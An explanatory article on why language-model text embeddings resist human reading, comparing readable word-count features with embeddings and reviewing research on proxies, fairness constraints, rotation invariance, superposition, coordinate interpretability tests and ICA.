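# Why text embeddings from language models cannot be read by people, and what that prevents in feature engineering and auditing

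## Feature engineering for text, and what an embedding puts in its place

Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a program may decide whether a comment is toxic, whether an email is spam, or which disease a patient's account of their symptoms points to. Such programs, called classifiers, take numbers as input, so each text must first be converted into a row of numbers of fixed length. For decades people designed these rows by deciding which properties of a text to record, with one column for each property. Feature engineering is this work of choosing, removing, combining or adding a classifier's input columns. A feature here is a property of a text that someone could state in words, such as "mentions a hospital".

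Many current classifiers learn instead from a text embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model produces from the text. The numbers hold a lot of information about the text, but they have no labels to explain what each one means. This matters most to those who must control or answer for what a classifier relies on, such as a hospital that does not want a diagnosis to depend on the appointment date, or an employer whose job recommendations must not depend on gender.

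### A table that an expert can read

In the simplest readable table, each row is a text, each column is a word, and each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the text. A common refinement, TF-IDF, scales a count down when the word occurs in many of the texts, so a word like "the" has little effect. Logistic regression, a standard classifier for such tables, learns one weight per column, multiplies each count by its column's weight, and adds up the results to get a score. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives a probability of one half.

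Take an invented toxicity classifier that flags any text scoring above a threshold of 0, and give it the text "gay couple, please advise".

| Column | Weight | Count in the text | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill | +2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| idiot | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| gay | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| please | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **+0.3** |

The other words have a weight of zero. The score of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of about 57%, so the classifier flags a polite request as toxic. An expert can find the cause in a minute by reading the weights. Deleting the "gay" column lowers the score to −0.5, and the request passes.

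The numbers are invented, but the fault is real. Online communities filter comments with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit. An early version gave high toxicity scores to harmless texts containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), and a later version reduced the problem without eliminating it. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) attribute the problem to the training data, where people often mention these groups disrespectfully. A classifier trained on such comments learns to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

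The repair in the example depends on four operations. The expert can name a column, meaning that they know which property of the text it records. They can also remove a column, add another, and check after training whether the weight each column received makes sense. These last three operations would be guesswork if the expert could not name the columns.

Checking weights is still ordinary practice. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) trained logistic regression on TF-IDF columns for two African languages with little data, and plotted the words with the largest weights across five splits of the data. The weights were largely the same across splits. Anyone who speaks the language can read such a list and judge whether the words are abusive.

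Adding a column takes more thought than deleting one, but deleting the column for "gay" also discards whatever the word contributed to catching real abuse. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) describes a model that gave the sentence "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic. The study also found clusters of harmless comments in which "gay" appeared alongside words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT". An expert could add a column for "gay" together with one of those words and let training give it a negative weight. The study also found that more than 1% of the test comments were automatically generated pages starting with "redirect talk:". These are candidates for deletion because they are all harmless and don't help a model learn what abuse looks like.

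### How a language model turns a text into an embedding

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list using the lists of other tokens, so the numbers for "couple" come to depend on the "gay" in front of it. For a text of n tokens, the model outputs n lists of equal length. The classifier needs a single list, however long the text, so a step called pooling reduces the n lists to one.

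Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, write pooling as a weighted sum:

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the list for token i and x is the embedding of the whole text. Average pooling, usually called mean pooling, sets every α to 1/n. Last-token pooling sets αₙ to 1 and all the others to 0. In the models behind chatbots, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's list can draw on the whole text.

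For short texts, the choice between mean pooling and last-token pooling matters little. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares the two on a three-billion-parameter Llama model and finds them within about 0.015 of each other on F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, with mean pooling ahead on one dataset and last-token pooling on the other. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) finds that the quality of last-token embeddings falls sharply as the input grows, while mean pooling holds steady. Max pooling keeps the largest value that any token has at each position in the vector. It preserves a signal that only a few tokens carry, which averaging would dilute, and it did best on two of the three tasks in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance records.

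The list can come from a dedicated embedding model or from a hidden layer of a general language model. EmbeddingGemma, a dedicated model built at Google and described in *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025), has 24 layers, uses mean pooling and returns 768 numbers per text. Much of its training is contrastive. The model receives pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and training pulls their embeddings closer while pushing those of unrelated texts apart. To use a general language model instead, a developer runs the text through it, stops partway and copies out the last token's list, which was never meant as a summary. Most of the open models that Zhang and colleagues tabulate return between 384 and 4,096 numbers.

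The classifier can stay the same when embeddings replace word counts. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025), for example, describes feeding 768-number embeddings to logistic regression. The model still learns one weight per column, multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. But in a word-count table, the row for "gay couple, please advise" has only four non-zero cells, each in a column labeled with a word. In the embedding, nearly all 768 numbers are non-zero, and each is a coordinate, meaning a number identified only by its position.

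### Why classifiers moved to embeddings

The invented classifier flags "I could kill for that cake" with a score of +2.0 but lets through "people like you should not be allowed to breathe" with a score of 0. Word counts ignore context and cannot connect two phrasings that share no words. Embeddings help with both problems. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) describe word-count representations as very transparent but note that they cannot match paraphrases and do relatively poorly on standard benchmarks.

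The other reason was the labour that a ready-made embedding saves. Hand-made features take a long time to design, depend on people who know the field, and are hard to carry over from one application to the next (Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia, 2024, *The Text Classification Pipeline*).

Embeddings do improve accuracy, by an amount that depends heavily on the task. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) sorted 378 public submissions about the site of a German nuclear waste repository into 14 categories, training on half of them and testing on the rest, with ten different splits. A linear model on 768-number embeddings beat every alternative they tried there, including the same kind of model on word counts and several much larger language models that received instructions but no training examples. *Spend Classification Without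 Leakage* (2026) tests purchasing records, separating item descriptions that repeat earlier ones from those with new wording. On the new wording, embeddings raised accuracy from 29.2% to 34.8% in one dataset and from 73.9% to 76.6% in another, but most of the accuracy gap between repeated and new descriptions remained.

When a task depends mainly on vocabulary, readable features such as word counts lose little accuracy compared with embeddings. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF with logistic regression reaches an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bad text higher than a randomly chosen good one. For a Polish safety classifier, *Baszta* (2026) reports scores of 0.868 for word and character counts and 0.911 for a fully fine-tuned language model. On text from a different source, the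 scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496, and the language model's lead shrank slightly. A developer who uses embeddings by default may therefore be giving up a readable input for a few points of accuracy. Giving it up seems much more worthwhile on tasks where people can say the same thing in many different ways.

### What the expert can no longer do

*Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting problem for embeddings from the language model Mistral-7B, taken from the last token after layer 16 of 32. Let C be the set of all features that texts can contain, and D the number of coordinates in the embedding. A single text contains only a few members of C. For example, "How can I build a bomb?" contains "dangerous item" and "inquiry". But C has far more than D members, so there are too few coordinates to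 give each feature its own. Wu and colleagues assume this rather than measure it, but the assumption is plausible given how many things a text can be about.

C includes features that the developers do not want the classifier to use. These unintended features may be sensitive, such as gender, or merely irrelevant to the task, such as the name of the hospital in a diagnosis. With a readable table, the expert goes through the columns and marks them. With an embedding, nobody has listed the members of C, so the expert cannot identify the unintended features or engineer the input.

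An expert can work with a very long list of features if each one has a name. The word table in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* has 10,000 columns, more than twice as many as a 4,096-number embedding, and an expert can still sort them by weight and read the top hundred. With an embedding, each of the four operations fails in a different way. Coordinate 412 has no name, because many features share it. Deleting it removes a small part of each of those features without fully removing any. Anyone can look up its weight, say +0.03, but they learn nothing from it. Anyone can also add a column that records whether the text mentions a hospital, but the embedding may well hold that information already, and then the expert can't see how training divides the weight between the new column and the old coordinates.

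### What deleting a column never guaranteed

Word tables gave experts less control than this contrast suggests. In the example, the expert deleted "gay" and left the other weights alone. In practice, a developer would retrain the classifier on the remaining columns. If insulting comments about gay people often contain "couple" or "pride", retraining can shift weight onto those words, because they still predict the labels. Suppose retraining gives "couple" a weight of +0.6. The text "gay couple, please advise" then scores 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, and the classifier flags it again.

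Deleting a feature stops its direct influence, which runs through its own column, but not its indirect influence, which runs through other features correlated with it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a job recommender whose developers delete the gender field but leave the first name "Alice" in the profile. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) introduces the distinction with the classic case of redlining in American housing loans. Lenders left race out of the decision but used the zip code, which is strongly linked to race in a segregated city.

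A proxy can combine several columns. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a decision tree trained on census data without the marital status field. The tree still contained a strong proxy for marital status, which combined relationship status with other fields. Deleting all of those fields might have hurt the model's performance.

Adler and colleagues propose a stricter standard for removal, under which a feature is gone only when nobody can predict it from the remaining columns. To measure indirect influence, they change each remaining column as little as possible so that its values have the same distribution whether or not the feature is present. They then run the unchanged classifier on the adjusted data and take the loss of accuracy as the feature's influence. They acknowledge that the procedure cannot guarantee removing all of the influence, because it adjusts one column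 at a time.

A cheaper check uses covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, apply it to a sensitive attribute and the classifier's score:

Cov(z, s) ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) · sᵢ

N is the number of texts, zᵢ is the value of the removed feature for text i, z̄ is its average, and sᵢ is the score the classifier gives text i without that feature as an input. For logistic regression, sᵢ is the weighted sum from the example. Suppose there are four texts. Two mention "gay" (z = 1) and score +0.1 and +0.4 after retraining, and two do not (z = 0) and score −0.5 and 0. The average of z is 0.5, so the covariance is (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125. The covariance is positive because texts that mention "gay" still score higher, even though the classifier no longer has that feature as an input.

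Zafar and colleagues use the measure during training. The classifier still minimises its errors, but the covariance must stay between −c and c for some small number c. The developer needs the sensitive attribute only for the training data, and the finished classifier makes its decisions without it. Lowering c weakens the link between the attribute and the score but may reduce accuracy. If the attribute and the labels are closely correlated in the training data, the loss can be more than the developer will accept. For such cases, they also give a reversed version, which fixes the permitted loss of accuracy and makes the covariance as small as possible within that limit. Neither version guarantees that the score is independent of the attribute, because covariance captures only a straight-line relationship and can be zero when the score depends on the attribute in a more complicated way.

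The score sᵢ may come from any classifier, including one that runs on embeddings. In a word table, the deleted column already contains zᵢ, but for an embedding-based classifier somebody has to think of the feature and then label every text for it. Wu and colleagues add that even a method for extracting features from the embedding would leave too few examples. They calculate that if a feature occurs in 1% of texts, estimating its average strength to within a tenth of a standard deviation at 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 384 occurrences, and so about 38,416 texts, where real datasets usually have thousands. The figure depends on the precision they ask for; a margin of three tenths would reduce it to about 4,300. Small samples also hamper the check on word tables, since a word can be just as rare, but the missing column is a problem only for embeddings.

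## Reading the coordinates of an embedding, and why it fails

An expert given a table without column names can try to name the columns. For example, they can sort the texts by coordinate 412, read the twenty with the highest values, and write down what those texts share. If all twenty mention a hospital, the expert can name the column and decide whether to keep or remove it. People have tried this on embeddings for more than ten years with poor results, for two separate reasons. The first is that a language model would work just as well with countless other sets of coordinates, so there is no reason to expect a feature to line up with any of the coordinates it has. The second, which Wu and colleagues assume, is that an embedding holds more features than it has coordinates.

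### The same embedding in other coordinates

If an embedding has only two coordinates, (3, 1), and a classifier has the weights (2, −1), the score is 3·2 + 1·(−1) = 5. A rotation turns the whole space around its origin, and each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. If the rotation matrix has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the embedding's new coordinates are 0.6·3 − 0.8·1 = 1 and 0.8·3 + 0.6·1 = 3. The same rotation changes the weights to (2, 1), and the score is still 1·2 + 3·1 = 5.

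An expert who reads the contributions, as in the toxicity table, would explain the same score differently after the rotation. In the original coordinates, coordinate 1 adds 6 and coordinate 2 subtracts 1, so only coordinate 1 raises the score. After the rotation, coordinate 1 adds 2 and coordinate 2 adds 3, so both raise it. The text and the classifier are the same, and the contributions add up to 5 both times. With any number of coordinates, a rotation can change the contributions without changing their total, because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x for every rotation R, embedding x and list of weights w.

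Lengths and angles also stay the same. A second text with the embedding (1, 2) moves to (−1, 2). Its length is still √5, and the cosine of its angle with the first text is still 5/√50 ≈ 0.71. Contrastive training compares texts by cosines like this one, so its loss is the same for both sets of coordinates and does not favor either. Park, Kim and Ko (2025) raise this objection in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* to earlier attempts to interpret search models one coordinate at a time.

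The choice of coordinates matters when a method treats each coordinate separately. For example, one way to save storage is to keep only the sign of each number. The two texts above then look identical in the original coordinates, where both are (+, +), but different in the rotated ones, where they are (+, +) and (−, +).

Choosing columns with a lasso has the same weakness. The lasso, a standard tool for tables with too many columns, adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + …. This penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, and the developer keeps the columns whose weights are not zero. A ridge penalty uses the squares of the weights instead, and shrinks them without dropping any. Suppose for simplicity that the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and that the classifier minimises squared error. A lasso penalty of strength 1 then moves each weight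 1 closer to zero, stopping at zero, and a ridge penalty of strength 1 halves each weight.

| | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Weights without a penalty | (2, −1), score 5 | (2, 1), score 5 |
| Weights with ridge | (1, −0.5), score 2.5 | (1, 0.5), score 2.5 |
| Weights with lasso | (1, 0), score 3 | (1, 0), score 1 |

The lasso keeps coordinate 1 and drops coordinate 2 in both cases, but coordinate 1 is a different direction in each, so the two classifiers disagree about the text. Ridge gives the same score either way because a rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights. The lasso makes sense on a word table, where somebody chose the columns for a reason, but the columns it keeps from an embedding depend partly on which coordinate axes training happened to produce. Keeping 40 of 768 columns gives a developer a smaller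 classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on 40 features.

### Where a feature would have a reason to line up

Some lists of numbers inside a language model do have special coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a coordinate system a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture or the training makes it different from its rotations. The usual cause is an activation function, a step that a network applies to each number separately. ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero. It leaves (1, 2) unchanged but turns a rotated version, (−1, 2), into (0, 2), so rotating the numbers before a ReLU would change what the model computes. This makes features more likely to line up with single coordinates, though often they still don't. Many units in the early layers of the image network InceptionV1 clearly detect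 one thing, such as a curve, but Elhage and colleagues found that such units seem rare in large language models.

Most text embeddings come from parts of a model without such a step. For each token, the layers of a language model pass along a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this list, and adds its output to it, through a full matrix of weights. Wu and colleagues' embedding is the last token's list after layer 16. If you rotate the stream and every matrix to match, the model's outputs stay the same but the coordinates are entirely different.

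In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the residual stream of a trained model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced the model's normalisation step with a version that doesn't depend on the coordinates, which didn't reduce performance. Then they multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The model's loss, about 3.02, rose on average by much less than it varies between training runs with different random starting points.

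A feature that can point in any direction will usually spread over all the coordinates of an embedding. With d coordinates, each holds about 1/√d of the feature's strength, or 3.6% when d is 768. An expert studying coordinate 412 therefore sees a faint trace of "mentions a hospital", mixed with equally faint traces of all the other features in the embedding.

### More features than coordinates

If rotation were the only problem, it could be fixed completely by finding the right rotation to reverse it. Suppose the 3 in (3, 1) stands for "mentions a hospital" and the 1 for "asks a question". Both rotated coordinates mix the two features, but reversing the rotation separates them again. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses the difference between polysemanticity and superposition. A coordinate is polysemantic if it responds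 to several unrelated features, and a rotation can make coordinates polysemantic even when the features' directions are all at right angles to each other. In superposition, there are more features than coordinates, so the features' directions have to overlap and no rotation can give every feature its own coordinate.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can learn to do this. Their toy model receives five made-up features, some more important than others, and has to squeeze them into two numbers and then rebuild all five:

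h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the five feature values, h is the two-number summary, and x̂ is the model's reconstruction of x. Each column of W is the direction that the model assigns to one feature. The experiment varied how often the features are absent. When they are nearly always present, the model gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent from 80% of the inputs, the model stores four features in two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair. At 90%, it stores all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

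| Feature | Direction | After projecting out A | Length left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0.31, 0.95) | (0, 0.95) | 0.95 |
| C | (−0.81, 0.59) | (0, 0.59) | 0.59 |
| D | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0, −0.59) | 0.59 |
| E | (0.31, −0.95) | (0, −0.95) | 0.95 |

Suppose a model represents five features in two dimensions, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. If one direction lies along the first axis, the first coordinate responds to all five features and the second to four of them. Rotating the pentagon wouldn't make either coordinate correspond to a single feature, because each would still respond to at least four.

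The overlap causes interference. If only A is present, with strength 1, the summary is (1, 0). Measuring it along each direction gives 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The ReLU removes the negative values. Setting b to −0.31 also removes the false positives for B and E, but it reduces A to 0.69. This works as long as few features occur together, which is usually the case when features are sparse. If B and E are both present with strength 1, the summary is (0.62, 0), exactly what A alone would produce at strength 0.62, so the two numbers aren't enough to distinguish the cases.

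Suppose A is an unintended feature, such as the patient's gender, B is "chest pain" and C is "mentions a hospital". Projecting out A means removing the part of each summary that lies along A's direction. The four remaining features then lie on a single line. "Chest pain" at strength 0.62 and "mentions a hospital" at strength 1 both give 0.59 on that line, so removing gender has made it impossible to tell them apart.

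The toy model shows that a network can learn superposition in a simple setting, and that sparse features encourage it. Elhage and colleagues write that it's "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They chose the toy model's features and knew how often each occurred, but Shi and colleagues note that the features of a real embedding are usually unknown and have to be estimated.

Removing a feature also does much more damage in the pentagon than most removals would do in a real embedding. In n dimensions, the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, and projecting out one shortens the other by less than 0.1%. But features related in meaning may well overlap far more than random directions do, and an expert is likely to worry about those features. Small overlaps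 also add up. If a text has 50 other features, all at the same strength and in random directions, they add noise of about √(50/768) ≈ 0.26 to a measurement of the one that matters.

How much someone can recover from an embedding depends on the method they use. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, two sparse features stored in a single number. A linear method, which can only multiply and add, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU added, the unexplained part approaches zero as the features become rarer. More generally, a linear method that has to handle every combination of features needs an embedding whose length is nearly the square of the number of features present at once, while methods that search for a sparse explanation need a length only roughly proportional to that number. Logistic regression is a linear method, so it can measure a feature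 with a lot of noise even when the embedding contains that feature.

### What readers find in single coordinates

The classic experiments on whether people can interpret coordinates used word vectors, an older technology that gives each word one list of a few hundred numbers, whatever the context. GloVe and word2vec are the best-known kinds. Researchers tested people with the word intrusion test, which they borrowed from work on topic models. The experimenter picks a coordinate, takes the four words with the highest values on it, and adds an intruder, a word with a low value on that coordinate but a high value on another. A judge sees the five words in random order and has to find the intruder. The task is easy if the four words share a meaning. Otherwise the judge has to guess and will be right about one time in five.

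In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) gave an example from a coordinate that works, where "identity" is the intruder among "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". They compared ordinary word vectors with sparse ones, which were about ten times as long and had more than 90% of their entries at zero. Three judges found the intruder more often with the sparse vectors. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison with another sparse method, using a random sample of 300 coordinates for each kind of vector and three paid workers per question. They also printed the top words for some coordinates. On one GloVe coordinate, "mathematics", "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses" all have extreme values.

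Park and colleagues ran a similar test on a modern text embedding, the 768 numbers produced by a search model called SimLM. They used whole passages instead of words, with nine that scored high on a coordinate and one intruder, and had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, act as the judge. They compared the embedding's coordinates with the entries produced by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a few active entries in a much longer list.

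| Study | Judge | Chance | Given coordinates | Sparse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, four kinds of word vector | People | 20% | 57% | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | People | 20% | 23% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | People | 20% | 26% | 75% |
| Park and colleagues, SimLM text embeddings | Language model | 10% | 46% | 86% |

Only comparisons within a row mean much. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 highest-variance coordinates of each kind of vector, which may be why their ordinary vectors did so much better than those in the 2017 study. In Subramanian and colleagues' own test, Faruqui and colleagues' sparse method scored only 28% on GloVe and 42% on word2vec. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) points out that each coordinate either passes or fails the test, so the result doesn't show how interpretable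 a coordinate is.

SimLM's 46% is more than four times the chance rate, but it doesn't establish that nearly half of the coordinates have a meaning. The top nine passages out of 8.8 million are extreme cases, and the extremes along almost any direction may have something in common. Without the same test on random directions as a control, we can't tell from the 46% whether the given coordinates are any easier to name than others. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. Versions whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a high score doesn't prove that training found meaningful directions.

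An expert who names a coordinate from its highest-scoring texts can also be badly misled about the rest. The classifier uses the coordinate for every text, and nearly all texts fall in the middle of the range, where small contributions from many features determine the value. A label such as "hospitals" may fit the top nine passages but barely explain why one ordinary text has a value of 0.02 and another has −0.01.

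### Deleting coordinates at random

If each coordinate stood for a feature, deleting half of them would delete half of the features. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, using six text encoders and 26 datasets, 12 for classification and 14 for search. They deleted random coordinates, drawing a new random set ten times. The table gives the share of the original performance that remained after half of the coordinates were deleted.

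| Model | Coordinates | Classification | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| Contriever | 768 | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 97.8% | 95.9% |

It made little difference which coordinates were deleted, and deleting the last half gave much the same result. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise found no meaningful difference between keeping the first coordinates and keeping random ones. In a table with one column per word, deleting a random half of the columns would remove the column for "idiot" half of the time.

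Features that spread over all the coordinates would explain this well. The similarity of two texts is then a sum of hundreds of small terms, and a random half of the terms adds up to about half the sum. Takeshita and colleagues propose instead that a random deletion removes both harmful and helpful coordinates, so the effects largely cancel. They deleted one coordinate at a time and counted a coordinate as harmful if the score improved without it. For E5-large on classification, 430 of the 1,024 coordinates were harmful. But the scores after these single deletions all lay between about 0.7140 and 0.7146. If single coordinates hardly matter, chance alone would put many of the scores on either side of the original. Chance may not be the whole explanation, since deleting only the harmful coordinates raised Sentence-T5's search score above the original. The study does not establish why some coordinates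 are harmful.

Under either explanation, an expert is unlikely to remove a feature by deleting columns. If a developer deletes the 50 coordinates most closely linked to gender, the other 718 may still encode it. The study measured only whether the embedding remained useful for the task, not whether a particular unintended feature survived. But if topic and intent survive the loss of half the coordinates, there is little reason to expect gender to disappear.

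This robustness has limits. Takeshita and colleagues also removed half the numbers from the final list in Llama 3.1 8B, which the model uses to predict each next token. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to about 1%. A classifier uses an embedding once, but text generation uses a new one for every token, so there are many more points at which a small error can lead to a wrong answer.

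### Coordinates that do stand out

The given coordinates differ from rotated ones in one respect, contrary to what the rotation argument predicts. In the residual stream of large language models, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of their model. They also measured kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur and is 3 for a bell curve. If features pointed in random directions, the numbers in a token's list should follow a bell curve. The kurtosis was far above 3, and dropped to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the lists at random. The finished model nevertheless works equally well with the given or the rotated coordinates.

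They mainly suspected Adam, the algorithm that trains most language models. Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, using that parameter's history, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. They had ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors, but they didn't test Adam directly. Caples and Neuhaus tested it in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with SGD, a simpler algorithm whose steps don't depend on the coordinates. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a bell curve. With SGD, it stayed level with the bell curve throughout, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026), which reviews this and related evidence, concludes that the outliers' extreme size is mainly a by-product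 of the training algorithm and that models don't need it.

An outlier coordinate has unusually large values, but that doesn't mean anyone can say what it represents. Outliers are also few and mostly unimportant in finished text embeddings. Takeshita and colleagues found between one and five in five of their six models, and deleting them changed search results no more than deleting the same number of ordinary coordinates. The sixth, E5-Mistral, had 32, and it scored higher with those deleted (0.651) than with ordinary coordinates deleted (0.626). Whether individual coordinates have meanings is still an open question. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by a sparse autoencoder line up with the outlier coordinates, and *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) ties some coordinates of BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet to linguistic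 properties. But a coordinate can help predict a property without being readable as that property, because a feature spread over 768 coordinates leaves a trace in all of them, stronger in some than in others.

Developers can also make the order of the coordinates matter on purpose. Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, applies the training loss to several shortened versions of the embedding as well as to the full one:

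loss = c₆₄·L(x₁…x₆₄) + c₁₂₈·L(x₁…x₁₂₈) + … + c₇₆₈·L(x₁…x₇₆₈)

Each L is the ordinary loss computed from only the first 64, 128 or more coordinates, and each c is a chosen weight. The early coordinates appear in every term, so the total loss favours putting the most useful information there. EmbeddingGemma and several other recent models use this method. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) compared the first coordinates of three such models with shuffled coordinates and with the last ones. A text's nearest neighbours more often shared its fine-grained category when they were found using the first coordinates.

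The practical benefit of Matryoshka training is modest. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita et al., 2026) compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they used it. The early coordinates of the Matryoshka versions varied much more from text to text, but the ordinary versions performed as well or better until about 80% of the embedding was removed.

Matryoshka training doesn't make single coordinates readable either. If we rotate the first 64 coordinates among themselves, the next 64 among themselves, and so on, all lengths and cosines stay the same in the full embedding and in every shortened version. The training loss therefore stays the same too. Training can determine what information the first 64 coordinates hold as a group, but how that information is divided among them is still arbitrary.

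### Axes that people can name

The best evidence that embeddings have a readable structure comes from methods that ignore the given coordinates and look for better ones. One such method is independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals, such as the voices in a recording of several people talking at once. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) describes how to apply ICA to embeddings in three steps. The first step subtracts the average, so that every coordinate is centred on zero. The second, called whitening, rescales the space so that the embeddings are spread equally in every direction. The third searches for the directions along which the values look least like a bell curve.

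The search works because a sum of independent quantities looks more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do. Suppose two features each occur in a tenth of all texts, with the value 1 if present and 0 if not. Texts take only two values along a direction that belongs to one feature, but four values (0, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.2) along 0.6 times the first direction minus 0.8 times the second. With a few hundred more features mixed in, the values come close to a bell curve. Directions that are far from a bell curve are therefore good candidates for single features. Since the search considers every direction, rotating the embedding beforehand doesn't change what it can find.

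Musil and Mareček trained word2vec vectors with 512 coordinates and replaced the coordinates with 512 ICA components. On a collection of fiction, the top words of one component were "rumble", "booming", "roar" and other sounds, and those of another included "cats", "predators" and "rats". Multiplying the two components brought "growl", "barking" and "purr" to the top. In the word intrusion test on news text, people found the intruder for 31% of the original coordinates and 42% of the components, while guessing would find 20%. These scores understate the gap because they tested both ends of each component and usually only one end has a meaning, so the highest score one could expect was about 50%. GPT-4 found even more intruders for the components, and about as many as its predecessor for the original coordinates.

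Some of these axes recur across models. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) ran the method separately on word embeddings in several languages and found nearly the same axes in each. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) applied it to five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia, with 50,000 embeddings from each. More than 100 axes had the same meaning in all five. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, found no such axes. Since the models never shared coordinates, the agreement must come from the language they learned.

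ICA still doesn't give the expert a table like the old one. It can't return more components than the embedding has coordinates, so it can undo a rotation but can't separate features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is better suited to that because it returns a longer list. The components also depend on the data and may not match the features the expert needs. In the news collection, one component stood for the surnames of famous people called David. About 360 of the 512 components had the one-sided shape that Musil and Mareček take as a sign of meaning, and they think most of the others are noise. Each run gives slightly different results, though many components reappear, and *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) proposes clustering the results of repeated runs to find the reliable ones. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic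 Components in Embeddings* (2024) adds that the components are only approximately independent. Deleting one may therefore leave part of its information in others. Most of this work concerns embeddings of single words or tokens, and a text embedding has to hold many more features at once.

People therefore can't read the given coordinates, but the evidence suggests that the space as a whole has readable structure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared 207 pairs of models from different families, using a method that is unaffected by changes of coordinates. For each model, it computed how similar common English words are to one another, using each word's direction in the model's late layers. The patterns of similarity agreed at 0.91, on a scale where 1 means identical. Agreement fell to 0.54 when the directions were computed with random blocks instead of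 the trained ones. Two models can thus organise words in nearly the same way even if they share no coordinates.

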